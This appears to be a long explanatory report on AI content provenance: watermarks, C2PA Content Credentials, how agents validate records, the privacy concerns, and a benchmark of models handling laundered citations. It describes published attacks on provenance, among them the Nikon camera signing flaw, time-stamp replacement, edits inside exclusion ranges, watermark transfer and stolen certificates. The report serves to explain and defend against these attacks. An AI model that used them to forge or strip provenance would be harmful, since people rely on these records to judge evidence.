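The text watermark is the mark most likely to reach an agent intact, because it is in the words themselves. If someone pastes a few paragraphs from Claude into a blog, every agent that reads the blog receives the watermark.

As with images, though, an agent can't read the watermark without the detector. Presumably even an agent that runs on Claude can't, because the key belongs to the software that picks Claude's words and isn't in the text the model reads. Anthropic offers its detector as a private preview to the kinds of organisations listed in the Code, and to some companies that need to check their own Claude output. A newspaper's research agent might therefore get access through the newspaper, but a shopper's agent would not. For text, "machine-readable" means only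 that some approved software can read the mark, which is much less than most people would assume.

The European Commission wants providers to use standard detectors that anyone can build and, ideally, run on their own device. Until standards for watermark detection exist, providers may use their own detectors. The Commission intends this to be temporary but has set no end date.

Restricting agents' access to text detectors is reasonable while error rates are uncertain. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector wrongly flags 1% of human writing. An agent that checked 10,000 human-written pages would treat about 100 of them as AI-made, perhaps with nobody reviewing its decisions. These errors would matter more because models tend to overvalue authorship labels. An open detector would also help attackers. However, restricting access leaves most agents with no way to use the only mark that the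 Code requires on ordinary text.

Wider access would solve only part of the problem. Anthropic's detector can't recognise another company's text, even if that company also uses SynthID, because the keys differ. An agent could query every signatory's detector, get a negative result from each, and still be reading the output of a model whose developer doesn't mark text.

### The privacy objection

*How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) reports a warning from WITNESS, a human rights group that generally supports AI transparency rules. WITNESS imagines a documentary filmmaker who uses no AI but whose editing software supports C2PA. She gave her name and email address when she installed the software, and by default it adds her account details to the Content Credential of every file she exports. When she anonymously sends a clip of a labour dispute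 to a press freedom group, the file includes her name.

A record can also expose someone without naming them. WITNESS describes a government that collects an activist photographer's published files and uses the places, times and device codes in their records to map the photographer's movements, even if no single file is sensitive. This takes little effort because software can read the records. WITNESS also fears that governments could require creators to attach their identity before publishing, which would need no change to the C2PA standard.

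WITNESS (2026) made a more specific complaint, that the second draft of the Code mentioned privacy under other marking methods but not under signed metadata. In the final version, which partly addresses this complaint, Bontcheva and colleagues encourage companies to leave privacy-sensitive information out of the metadata. Any such information included at a user's request must comply with EU data protection law, and companies are encouraged to keep it separate from the AI label.

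The European Commission holds that marking concerns how content was made, not who made it, and that providers should not process information about the creator to mark content. Anthropic similarly says that neither its watermark nor its Content Credentials identify the user.

These replies deal fairly well with the marks that AI companies add. They don't help the filmmaker, because Article 50 doesn't apply to footage made without AI. Her name got into the file through an optional part of the record and a bad default setting, which the software's maker could change. The fear of compulsory identification is about what governments will do, so better software can't settle it. But WITNESS is right that the format already has room for names, and laws such as Article 50 give companies a reason to build the format into more products.

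Masnick also objects that a bare "AI was used" mark puts people who write in a second language, or who have certain disabilities, in the same category as people who set out to deceive. The Commission recognises this problem by exempting translation, grammar correction and assistive technology, but Anthropic's watermark on translations brings part of it back. If agents gained access to the detector and, like some models in the disclosure experiments, rated AI-made text lower, these writers would lose out.

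An agent that checked for marks by sending every page to an online detector would show the detector's owner what its user reads. The Code requires companies to delete submitted content immediately after checking it, but lets them keep limited traffic logs for security. A detector on the user's device would avoid the problem. Software can already check a C2PA signature on the device, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic offer watermark detection as an online service.

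## How does an AI agent read a C2PA record?

A Content Credential is the easiest of these marks for a developer to check, because the checking software is free and nobody has to grant access to a detector. The agent relies on a separate program, called a validator, to open the file, run the checks and return the result as text. How much the agent can conclude depends on which checks the validator ran and how much detail it returned.

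### What a record contains

When a driver photographs a dented car door with a phone that supports C2PA, the phone's software writes several assertions, such as when it created the picture and on what device. It then lists the assertions in a claim, with a hash of each one, and signs the claim with a secret key. The assertions, claim and signature together form a manifest, as C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) explains. The signature covers only the claim, but the claim contains the assertions' hashes, so a later check will also detect a change to any assertion.

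One assertion has to be a *hard binding*, which ties the record to this particular picture. It is a hash of the file's data, excluding the part that holds the record. Without it, a genuine record from one photograph would look just as valid attached to another.

A file can collect several manifests. If the driver crops the picture in an editing program that supports C2PA, the program adds a new manifest and lists the original photograph in it as an ingredient. Ingredients can also be pictures placed inside a larger one, or inputs to a generative model, such as a prompt. The newest manifest is called the active manifest, and a validator checks the file only against the hard binding in that manifest. Later editors may remove some assertions from older manifests, for example to protect someone's privacy, but the standard forbids removing the list of actions or the hard binding.

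If a website or messaging app strips the record, software can find a stored copy through a *soft binding*, C2PA's term for a watermark or fingerprint used to look up the record. This works only if the creator has put a copy in an online repository.

In its guidance for implementers, C2PA warns that someone could transfer a watermark to a different picture, and suggests comparing fingerprints as a second check. Because a fingerprint alone finds near matches rather than exact ones, C2PA recommends that a person review the results. An agent could compare the two pictures with its own vision model, but a near match might differ in the detail that matters, such as the dent.

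### What the record contains about AI

The main AI label in a record is a field called `digitalSourceType`. It usually belongs to an action, which is an entry for one step in the file's history. For a picture that a model made from scratch, the action might look like this, with the source type's full web address shortened to its last part:

```json
{
  "action": "c2pa.created",
  "when": "2026-10-03T09:12:00Z",
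  "softwareAgent": { "name": "Example Image Maker" },
  "digitalSourceType": "trainedAlgorithmicMedia"
}
```

The possible values come from an IPTC vocabulary. C2PA lists three for generative AI and one for human work:

- `trainedAlgorithmicMedia` is for content that a model made entirely.
- `compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia` is for existing content that someone corrected, enhanced or added to with a generative model.
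- `compositeSynthetic` is for a mixture in which at least one element is AI-generated.
- `humanEdits` is for content that a person made or edited.

To describe a picture correctly, a program must read its ingredients as well as the latest of these values. When a person retouches an AI-generated image, the new manifest starts with an "opened" action and then records `humanEdits`. The AI origin is in the ingredient, so a program that skips the ingredients will present an AI-generated picture as human work.

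Searching the whole record for `trainedAlgorithmicMedia` would cause the opposite mistake, because C2PA uses that value in one sample where AI only enhanced an existing picture. It uses the composite value in another, where AI removed a tree from the background. The web address begins with "http" in most samples but "https" in one. The samples are guidance rather than binding rules, but developers will copy them, so software that looks for one exact string is likely to miss some AI content.

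An action can also give the exact area that changed. In the sample with the tree, C2PA specifies the corner, width and height of a rectangle in pixels. The same field can identify paragraphs in a document or seconds in a recording. An agent assessing car damage can then check whether the rectangle covers the dent, which it couldn't do with only an "edited with AI" label. The field is optional because some editing tools don't work in defined areas.

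The newer `c2pa.ai-disclosure` assertion describes the model and how much a person was involved:

```json
{
  "modelType": "diffusion",
  "modelName": "Example Image Maker 2",
  "contentProfile": { "humanOversightLevel": "prompt_guided" }
}
```

An action or ingredient refers to this assertion, which isn't used on its own. The oversight level serves much the same purpose as the supervision levels in the proposed ATML format, but it is part of an existing signed standard. Only `modelType` is mandatory, so an agent can't rely on finding the oversight level or even the model's name.

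### How a program checks the record

Version 2.3 of the C2PA technical specification (C2PA, 2026), which version 2.4 has since replaced, lists the phases of validation "in no particular order". A natural sequence starts with finding the record and ends with reading it.

| Check | Possible failure | What the failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Find the record | No record, or a stored record that the program can't fetch | The file never had a record, has lost it, or has one the program can't reach |
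| Compare the file with the hash in the hard binding | Hash mismatch | The file has changed since signing, or the record belongs to another file |
| Check the signature and the assertions' hashes | Signature or assertion mismatch | The record has changed since signing, or the signature came from a different key |
| Check the certificate's dates and status | Expired or revoked certificate | The signer had no valid certificate at the relevant time |
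| Look for the certificate's issuer on the trust list | Untrusted signer | The record may be intact, but nothing confirms who signed it |
| Read the assertions | Missing or malformed assertion | The record breaks the standard's rules, perhaps because of a software bug |

The first step is to find the record, and two programs can get different results from the same file. A program looks inside the file and, if the record isn't there, should try other places, such as an address given in the file's ordinary metadata or a neighbouring file with the same name and the ending ".c2pa". Not every product does this. The Gemini app doesn't support remotely stored records, according to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, so it may find nothing where another program finds a complete history.

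A hash mismatch means either that someone changed the picture or that the program picked up the wrong record, and C2PA accepts that a validator can't tell which. Even a change to the picture needn't be dishonest. Google Cloud explains that C2PA treats any edit made with a tool that doesn't support the standard as tampering, which would include brightening a dark photograph.

A C2PA record can fail validation because its signing certificate has expired, even if nobody has changed the file. Signing software can obtain a time-stamp from an independent authority, and the validator then checks whether the certificate was valid at that time. Without a trusted time-stamp, the validator checks the certificate against the current date, so a photograph that passed last year can fail this year.

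Checking whether the issuer has revoked the certificate can require an online query. C2PA makes this query optional because it could reveal to an observer which file someone is checking. A program that skips the query must report this in its results, but the record can still pass validation.

C2PA uses three names for a record's overall state. A *Well-Formed* record follows the rules of the format. A *Valid* one also has an intact signature from a certificate that was in date and not known to be revoked. A *Trusted* record is a Valid one whose signer's certificate traces back to an issuer on the trust list. The picture itself counts as valid only if it also matches the hard binding.

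The detailed results can be misread because they group different kinds of problem together. A sample in C2PA's *Content Credentials JSON (crJSON) File Format Specification* puts an untrusted certificate and a malformed list of actions under "failure", even though the signature and the hash both pass. A broken hash would also appear there. If a developer tells the agent only that validation failed, the agent can't distinguish an altered photograph from an intact one whose signer the program doesn't recognise.

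C2PA advises software not to display a record's contents if the record isn't Valid or the file no longer matches it. Software that displays them anyway must warn people not to attribute the information to the signer. The text an agent receives needs to include this warning too. Otherwise, the agent may report that a well-known camera maker vouched for a picture when the signature no longer supports that claim.

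### Why the model doesn't check the record itself

A vision model doesn't normally receive the record, and even a model given the whole file would be bad at validating it. It would have to compute a hash over millions of bytes, where a single error changes the entire result, and then do exact arithmetic on very large numbers. It would also need the current trust list, which changes after the model's training ends. An agent that can run code could start the check itself, but the code would perform the validation.

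Developers can connect a validator to an agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of giving language models access to outside tools. The free program *c2pa-mcp 0.2.0* offers an agent two tools, one for files on the computer and one for files at a web address. Both return whether the reading succeeded, whether the file has credentials, and either the record's data or an error message. Another small open-source tool, *is-it-ai-mcp*, reports separately what the record declares about the image's origin and whether that declaration still matches the file. Reporting these separately is sensible because an agent needs both facts and could easily confuse them.

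The result depends partly on which trust lists the program has loaded. When it starts, c2pa-mcp downloads the official trust lists for signers and time-stamps, plus an interim list for content signed before January 2026. If the network is down, it continues without them and logs a warning that the agent may never see. The program could then report the signer of the same photograph as trusted one day and unknown the next. *Introducing Credentio* describes Google's open-source validator, which lets the developer supply either the official list or a custom one.

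The agent also has to trust the program's result. C2PA describes its JSON report format as a derived view of the record that is "not independently verifiable". This matters little when the agent's own developer runs the validator. But if another agent sends the report, the recipient needs the original file and has to run the check again, because anyone can write a report that gives the result as "trusted".

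### Checking services from Google, OpenAI and Digimarc

People can check a file without installing anything. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) points them to a free website that shows who signed an uploaded file, when, and with what tool. Companies have added their own services, some of which agents can call.

Google's check in the Gemini app is for people. A signed-in user uploads a picture, video or recording and asks whether AI made it. Gemini looks for Google's SynthID watermark and for Content Credentials, then replies with a plain-language summary of the file's composition, edit history and use of AI. When Google launched the watermark check, Kohli and Richardson (2025) wrote in *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* that Gemini also uses "its own reasoning" in the answer. Users may therefore struggle to tell the result of a technical check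 from the model's opinion of the picture.

The app allows about ten image checks in any 24 hours. It reads only records in version 2.2 of the standard or later, and may not accept records from products outside C2PA's list of conforming products. Google also overstates what a negative watermark result means. It tells users on its help page that the image "wasn’t created or edited by Google AI", but acknowledges on the same page that the watermark can become undetectable after many alterations.

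An agent can call OpenAI's Content Provenance API directly. For an image, the API returns separate results for the Content Credential and the SynthID watermark, with no overall verdict. OpenAI's *Content provenance* shows a response in which the Content Credential is trusted and names OpenAI as its issuer, but the watermark check finds nothing. An agent that looked only at the watermark result would miss a signed statement that the image came from OpenAI's image model.

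The record's state can be `trusted`, `valid`, `invalid` or `not_present`. A separate field, `outcome`, shows only whether the API found an OpenAI record of AI generation. A camera maker's record therefore produces `not_detected` even when nothing is wrong with it. The response may still give that record's issuer and state. A record that is `valid` but not `trusted` can also produce `detected`. An agent has to read the state and the outcome together, and a developer who passes on only the outcome discards most of the information.

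Google Cloud's AI Content Detection API is also for software, but it doesn't read C2PA records or any other transparency signal. According to Google Cloud's *Detect AI-generated images*, it uses machine-learning models to look for artifacts and noise patterns in the pixels, and returns a probabilistic estimate of whether an image is AI-generated. InfoQ's *Google Expands SynthID Adoption for AI Watermarking, Previews Content Detection API* (2026) presents the API as an extension of SynthID, which could lead developers to expect a watermark check. Only approved customers can call it, and InfoQ names Shutterstock, Snap and Canva among the early partners. Google Cloud warns customers not to base critical decisions on the API alone.

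Digimarc, which sells watermarking and authentication products, built its service specifically for agents. In a press release, Digimarc (2026) announced an MCP server that lets agents attach C2PA records to files, verify and retrieve records, and keep an audit log. The server attaches a record only if the agent's identity, the file's integrity and the timing of the request meet set criteria. Digimarc can also add a watermark in case the record gets lost. It launched the server in May 2026 with a small group of partners. The announcement doesn't include test results or specify what a verification returns. An agent that only needs to read a record can already use the free tools.

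### Example: a photo of a damaged car

An insurer might use an agent to handle small claims. A customer reports that another car hit hers on 3 October and uploads a photograph of the dented door. The agent calls a validator that the insurer runs on its own computers, and the validator returns one of four results.

If the record is intact and the signer is trusted, the agent may conclude that a recognised signer's software signed this exact file. It still has to read the assertions. If they describe a camera capture with no later edits, that is good evidence that the file came from a camera and that nobody has changed it since, but it isn't evidence that the car belongs to the customer or that the collision caused the dent.

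If a trusted time-stamp dates from 20 September, the photograph existed before the reported accident and can't show damage from it. A time-stamp from 5 October is less informative, because the software could have signed an older picture that day.

A trusted signer may also sign a record that describes an AI-generated picture. The word "trusted" could mislead an agent here, since it refers to the signer and not to the scene. Google Cloud notes that C2PA regards even an AI-generated image as "authentic" if its credentials are valid and describe how it was made. From such a record, the agent may conclude, with more confidence than any detector could give it, that the picture isn't a photograph of real damage. If the record instead describes a local AI edit, the agent should check whether the edited area overlaps the dent. Repainting the door matters more than removing a passer-by from the background.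 If the record doesn't give the area, the agent should ask for the unedited original.

If the signer is unknown, the agent can conclude only that the file and its record belong together and haven't changed since someone signed them. The name in the certificate is unconfirmed, so the assertions deserve little more weight than a typed caption. The signer may be unknown even if the customer did nothing unusual, because few products have passed C2PA's conformance tests. According to C2PA, testing began in June 2025, and 54 products from 31 companies had passed by mid-May 2026, when more than 120 other companies were interested and there was a queue to get in. A trust list may also have been missing when the validator started.

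An insurer may know a signer that isn't on C2PA's list, such as a partner garage that signs its own photographs. C2PA lets a validator keep a private "address book" for such signers. The validator may add an entry only when a user asks, and the specification defines users as human. The agent therefore shouldn't add a signer on its own initiative, and especially not at a customer's request.

A broken hash means the file isn't the one the signer signed, or the record belongs to a different file. The customer may have cropped the picture in an app that doesn't support C2PA, so the agent can't conclude that she cheated. It also can't rely on anything in the record, including a statement that a camera took the picture or that AI made it. The next step is to ask her for the original file from her phone. If the service reports only "invalid", the agent should first find out why, because Google lists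 unsupported versions and faulty software as common causes, along with improper changes.

When there is no record, the agent has learned nothing about how the picture was made and should assess the claim as it would any other with an unsigned photograph. It can still use OpenAI's API to look for that company's watermarks, but the insurer would be sending a customer's photograph to another company. OpenAI promises not to store checked files unless the law requires it, but provenance checks aren't eligible for its Zero Data Retention option.

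A large insurer might not get enough checks anyway. OpenAI's standard limits are strict, and its programme for higher ones currently excludes commercial fraud prevention, the insurer's purpose. OpenAI also advises customers to combine automated decisions with human review when the stakes are high, as they seem to be when an insurer refuses to pay for someone's car.

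## How can provenance records mislead?

The insurer's agent could handle all of those results correctly and still be wrong about the dented door. Its validator might find no record because an app had removed it, or find a trusted signature because somebody had misused the signer's key or camera. A genuine record can also leave out that AI made the picture, or a watermark in the picture may contradict the record. Researchers have documented all four problems, and several of them can happen without any dishonesty.

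### Lost records

Ordinary handling can remove a provenance record. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists screenshots, re-encoding and most upload paths among the causes, and *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds file conversion. A customer whose phone signed her photograph may therefore unknowingly send the insurer an unsigned copy. Someone can also remove the record to hide a picture's origin. C2PA acknowledges in its security guidance that the standard does not protect against complete removal.

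Software can sometimes use a watermark or fingerprint to recover a stored copy of a picture's provenance record, but a false match attaches a different picture's record. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026), a benchmark of these recovery methods, treats the rate of false matches as at least as important as how well a mark survives editing.

The hash in the recovered record can't always expose the mistake, because recompressing the photograph also causes a mismatch. Young and colleagues consider a recovered record low-confidence if its hash doesn't match. They would withhold it from the general public and give it to forensic investigators, who can weigh it against other evidence.

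### What a missing record is worth

Google's Messages app can now show the history of a picture that someone sends, but only if the file has Content Credentials. It doesn't judge whether any file is real or fake, as Sood (2026) reports in *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*. A developer might go further and have an agent treat a missing record as evidence that a photograph is fake. Whether that makes sense depends mostly on how many real photographs carry records.

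To see why, suppose that out of 1,000 photographs, 950 are real and 50 are fakes passed off as real. A valid record comes with 20% of the real ones and 2% of the fakes. That leaves 760 real photographs and 49 fakes without a record, so the chance that a photograph without one is fake is 49 in 809, or about 6%, up from 5% before anyone looked for a record. The second column shows what happens if 90% of real photographs carry a record instead.

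| Invented figures | 20% of real photos have a record | 90% of real photos have a record |
|---|---|---|
| Real photos without a record | 760 | 95 |
| Fakes without a record | 49 | 49 |
| Chance that a photo without a record is fake | about 6% | about 34% |

Even in the second column, about two in three photographs without a record are real, so an agent that rejected every photograph without one would usually be wrong.

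The calculation also assumes that forgers rarely obtain a valid record. If 20% of the fakes had one, the same share as the real photographs in the first column, 40 fakes and 760 real photographs would have none. The chance that a photograph without a record is fake would then be 5% again, so the agent would learn nothing from the missing record.

*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) makes the same argument without numbers. To deter people from removing records, a checker would have to treat missing records as suspicious, which works only if nearly all content, real or synthetic, carries them. Coverage that wide assumes a fairly stable, centralised online world without determined adversaries. C2PA (2025) designed Content Credentials to be opt-in, so the web as a whole may be a long way from such coverage.

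A missing provenance record could become meaningful much sooner in a single channel than across the web. If an insurer required customers to use an app that signs every photograph, a missing record would be a good reason to ask for the picture again. The agent needs to know what share of photographs from its own source carry records, because a web-wide average could mislead it badly.

Young and colleagues expect people to become more sceptical of unsigned content as provenance records spread. They worry that this will discredit genuine material, such as footage of human rights abuses from people who had no provenance tools.

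### Compromised keys and cameras

A flaw in one camera model can produce misleading provenance records. On 27 August 2025, Nikon released firmware that let its Z6 III attach C2PA records to photographs. The photographer Adam Horshack discovered that the camera could also sign images it hadn't taken, and Nikon had confirmed the flaw by 4 September. Horshack later obtained a valid signature on an AI-generated picture of a pug piloting a plane.

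Nikon suspended the service and told users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued for the cameras. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) quotes the email, which warned that the credentials on the affected images "cannot be used as proof of provenance". Honest photographers lost their credentials too, because Nikon could not use the certificates to tell their pictures from the fake pug image.

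Revoking a certificate works only if validators check for the revocation, and the available tools skipped that check by default. Horshack's images failed validation when he forced the tools to check. PetaPixel reported this in September 2025, but Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, date the revocation to November. Months later, they found that two C2PA-certified validators still disagreed about a signed AI image from Horshack's camera. Adobe's tool reported the signature as valid and Verifieddit reported it as invalid, but neither mentioned the revocation.

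Signing devices also differ in how well they can protect a key. Young and colleagues consider data centres the safest place to sign, because trusted administrators control the software and the keys. The owner of an ordinary PC can change almost any program on it, including the one that writes the record. Phones are better protected because Android and iOS can isolate the signing program and detect tampering with the system. For cameras and other offline devices, Young and colleagues think high-confidence results require a secure enclave, a protected area of the hardware.

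The iPhone 18 Pro, which Apple announced in September 2026, has an optional mode called Reference Image, in which the camera sensor signs the raw picture before any other part of the phone can alter it. If the user wants a viewable version, Apple's servers check the signature, do the minimum processing and sign the result. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, praises the design for keeping trust in the image separate from the photographer's identity, since every finished picture has the same Apple signature.

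Apple also runs an AI model that looks for raw data its sensors shouldn't physically be able to produce. If a series of pictures from one camera drifts too far from the expected pattern, Apple can revoke all images from that sensor. This is much narrower than Nikon's revocation, which covered every certified camera. But a sensor can take a genuine photograph of a screen showing a fake, and Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether the fraud checks look for this.

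### Criticisms of the C2PA standard

The Nikon test was part of what Golaszewski and colleagues describe as the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. Their team, which includes a researcher from the US National Security Agency, studied the specification, several validators and C2PA's certification programme. They also used formal methods, which check mathematically what a protocol allows an attacker to do.

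Someone can replace the trusted time-stamp in a provenance record without detection, because the time-stamp protects the signature but nothing in the signed data refers back to the time-stamp. Validators then display the new date with no warning that it may not be the original. An insurer's agent that compares this date with the date of an accident could reach the wrong answer even though the record passes its checks.

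A signature may also leave parts of a file unprotected. The standard allows these "exclusion ranges" partly so that people can remove private details, such as location, after taking a picture. Google's Pixel 10 Pro put the location in an exclusion range. When the researchers changed it, a certified validator displayed the false location and didn't detect the change. An agent would need to know which details the signature covers, but a summary of the record may omit this.

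Records can also expire too soon for official use. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later. Golaszewski and colleagues point out that US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. They also found certified validators that gave contradictory results for the same image, sometimes about whether AI had generated it.

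The researchers conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for high-stakes uses such as journalism or legal evidence. Their broadest claim is that C2PA fails all five of its security goals. C2PA itself claims only two of these, which are that validators can detect changes to the record and to the protected parts of the file. The researchers added the other three because they consider them essential to any provenance system. They also count a goal as failed if an attack is possible, regardless of how often anyone carries it out. The finding on revocation is the most useful to an agent's developer, because Horshack had already demonstrated the problem in real tools and a developer can choose a validator that checks for revocation.

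C2PA made revocation checks optional to protect privacy. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that a published list of revoked certificates would protect privacy better than an online query, because a program could download the whole list without revealing which certificate it was checking. The standard forbids such lists. Version 2.3 of the standard and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of the team's suggestions, but the team says version 2.4, from April 2026, addresses none of their concerns.

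Golaszewski and colleagues disagree with Young and colleagues about C2PA's certification programme. Young and colleagues, whose employer, Microsoft, co-founded C2PA, present the programme as a foundation for high-confidence validation. Golaszewski and colleagues found that it relies largely on what companies report about their own products and does not examine how the products work. They analysed version 0.1, so C2PA may have tightened the programme since.

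### Records that leave out the AI

A signer can mislead a reader by omitting a step, without forging anything. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that a cryptographic check can't reveal events that nobody recorded.

*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the C2PA specification doesn't require signers to declare that AI made a picture. Under C2PA's guidance for implementers, however, software should record whether it created a file or opened an existing one, and give a source type for newly created content. An image generator that follows the guidance will therefore declare the AI origin.

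A provenance record can omit the fact that AI made a picture. Suppose an app strips the record from an AI-generated picture, and a designer then opens the picture in an editing program. The program has no earlier record to list as an ingredient, and no rule requires it to look for a watermark, so it may sign a new record that mentions only the designer's edits. An agent shouldn't treat the omission as proof of fraud, because the designer may not know that AI made the picture.

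### When the record and the watermark disagree

A watermark can remain in an image that is given a new provenance record, and can contradict that record. To test such cases, Nemecek and colleagues generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL, an open image model, and marked them as AI-made with Pixel Seal, a watermark from Meta. They then attached signed records to copies of the images. Some records declared the AI origin and others mentioned only human editing, but both kinds passed the signature checks.

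The researchers then submitted one picture to the public Content Credentials website. The site didn't check for the watermark, so it described the picture as AI-generated or human-edited depending on which record was attached. It warned only that the signer was unrecognised, because the researchers had used their own certificate. They expect a trusted certificate would have removed that warning.

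The full test had 3,500 images. Besides the two signed sets, it included copies with neither signal, copies with only the watermark, and three more sets with the misleading record. Before signing those three sets, the researchers compressed the images, cropped them or simulated a screenshot. A program that read both signals together classified all 3,500 images correctly, including the 2,000 whose two signals conflicted.

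This perfect score shows that the comparison is easy when both signals are easy to read. The researchers had the right detector and knew which watermark to expect. The detector recovered at least 90% of the watermark's data from every processed image, well above the 75% it needed. A weaker watermark might have disappeared, leaving only the misleading record. Nemecek and colleagues consider that arguably more dangerous than a visible contradiction. All the pictures were AI-generated, so the test can't show how often the program would raise a false alarm on real photographs.

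The program seems likely to raise false alarms if used as described. It counts a record as disclosing AI only if the record gives the source type for content made entirely by a model. A photograph retouched with AI may correctly carry the composite source type instead. If that photograph also had an AI watermark, the program would presumably report a contradiction where there was none.

Nemecek and colleagues recommend that checking services read the two signals together and show users any conflict. They also suggest that C2PA could require signing software to look for an existing watermark before issuing a record. Both measures would depend on access to the detectors. OpenAI's API already returns both results for its own images, but leaves the comparison to the agent.

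Young and colleagues' flowchart would miss these contradictions because the program stops once it finds a valid record with a matching hash, and never looks for a watermark. Such a record confirms that the file is the one somebody signed, but not that the signer described it fully. Young and colleagues vouch for the description only when Microsoft both generated and signed the content online. If an agent needs to know whether AI made a picture, it is worth checking for a watermark too whenever a detector is available.

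A contradiction between a watermark and a provenance record doesn't show which one is wrong. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* treats it as a concrete reason to investigate, which seems right. The watermark may be correct and the record incomplete. But a real photograph can pick up a watermark from a small AI edit, and Nemecek and colleagues cite attacks that transfer watermarks between images. An agent that always believed the watermark would sometimes dismiss real photographs.

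### Reversal attacks

Young and colleagues use the term "reversal" for attacks that make real media look synthetic or synthetic media look real. In their first example, someone makes a trivial AI edit to a genuine photograph, and its provenance record correctly shows that AI changed part of it. A service that reduces the record to "AI-modified" makes the whole photograph look fabricated. Young and colleagues recommend displaying the edited area and, where possible, a thumbnail of the original, so that viewers can judge how much the edit matters. An agent with a vision model could also compare the edited photograph with the original if its validator passes on the thumbnail.

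In the second example, someone uses a stolen certificate to sign a false statement that a camera took an AI-generated picture. A good validator will warn the user if someone has reported the theft and the trust list is up to date, but even a careful one may display the false statement if nobody has noticed the theft. In a third example, someone changes the unsigned date on a real photograph so that an old disaster appears to be happening now. Checking services can avoid this error by ignoring unsigned metadata, and an agent's developer could apply the same rule.

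To work out which results deserve confidence, Young and colleagues listed 60 combinations of what a C2PA check, a watermark check and a fingerprint search might return. Only 20 justify high confidence. All 20 come down to two situations:

- The file has a valid record that matches it.
- A watermark in the file leads to a stored record that matches it.

The share of files that would pass could be higher or lower than a third, because some combinations are far more common than others. Young and colleagues expect most files to produce no usable result until more of the world adopts C2PA. They assumed that a secure data centre had created and signed the content, so files from PCs and older cameras deserve less confidence.

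AI detectors can fill some of the gaps, but the better a detector performs, the more people trust it, and the more harm its remaining mistakes can do. Young and colleagues suggest that Microsoft's own detectors might reach about 95% accuracy on pictures from known generators when nobody is trying to fool them. They also cite research in which ready-made detectors scored below 70% on difficult tests.

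### One rule, many readers

AI systems already make or influence decisions based on pictures, from insurance claims to drone strikes, as Ibrahim (2026) argues in *Image Authentication Should be a Condition of AI Decisions*. Ibrahim fears that unverified pictures will let fraud spread at scale. Ibrahim works for Truepic, which sells image authentication and so has an interest in the argument. But any mistake in a checking rule is more serious when the reader is automatic.

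With the invented figures above, an agent that rejected every photograph without a record would reject 760 of the 950 real ones if 20% of them carried records, and 95 if 90% did. Human claims handlers might make the same mistake, but they don't all make it about the same photograph, and a customer can ask for a second opinion. If several insurers use copies of one agent with the same rule and validator, a second opinion will probably repeat the first. The agents would also tend to wrongly reject photographs from the same people each time, such as those who have older phones or rely on an app that strips records.

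An agent can also accept records it should reject. A false record that gets past one copy of the agent will probably get past the others until someone updates the validator or trust list. But a developer can also fix every copy at once, for example by turning on revocation checks, while an employer would have to retrain each claims handler.

Some errors would remain even with perfect records. Wu and colleagues describe an accounting team that accepts a fabricated screenshot as proof of payment instead of checking the transaction records. An agent with access to the company's bank account can look up the payment, but an agent that can only validate the screenshot may approve the same fraud thousands of times. Wu and colleagues also warn against treating several matching pictures as strong confirmation, because current image generators can keep a person or object consistent across a set. For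 example, four matching photographs of a dented door may all have come from one reference image.

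## Do agents use provenance information once they have it?

Even when a record is truthful and a validator reports it correctly, the model still has to work out from the report where the picture or claim came from and take that into account in its answer. If another agent will finish the task, the model also has to pass the conclusion on. A model can be good at one of these and bad at the others.

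No published experiment seems to give models real C2PA results and measure whether their decisions change. The nearest is *Dissecting Agentic Forensics* (2026), in which a model weighs the outputs of several image-forgery detectors. The researchers score whether the model judges the image correctly and whether it relies on a detector designed for that kind of manipulation. Neither score measures whether a model uses a signed record. The rest of the evidence comes from tests with citations, source names and newspaper mastheads, which also indicate where something came from but are not signed.

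### Five web pages with one weak source

Suppose an agent looks up when the town of Veramoor was founded. Five web pages agree on 1204, but their citations all lead back to an anonymous forum post whose author was guessing. Given this case, GPT-4o-mini called the date "widely documented", whereas a careful reader would report it as one person's guess.

The example comes from *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026), which tested twelve models on 100 such scenarios. Claude Opus wrote the scenarios about invented people, places and things so that no model could answer from memory. For each page, the models saw the text, the web domain and which other pages it cited. Their instructions were to answer the question and state how well established the answer was. A separate model then judged whether each answer presented the claim as established fact.

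Because a model could do well on these scenarios by doubting everything, Jiao and colleagues added 96 matching controls in which at least two independent primary records support the same claim. Seven of the twelve models presented the weak claim as established in 29% to 96% of scenarios. The other five did so in 0% to 5% and still accepted 79% to 100% of the well-supported claims.

The weak source often admitted its weakness in its own text, and a model could notice the admission without following any links, so this result may not cleanly separate models that trace citations from models that don't. Jiao and colleagues ran a second test with 100 pairs of scenarios in which all the pages had the same neutral wording. The two versions in each pair differed only in two citation links, which determined whether the pages led back to one origin or to two independent ones.

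| Share of claims presented as established | Weak source | Independent sources | Neutral pages, one origin | Neutral pages, two origins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70% | 100% | 72% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B | 53% | 97% | 76% | 69% |
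| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| o3 | 5% | 100% | 12% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 100% | 68% | 75% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% | 4% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 79% | 53% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 92% | 0% | 50% |

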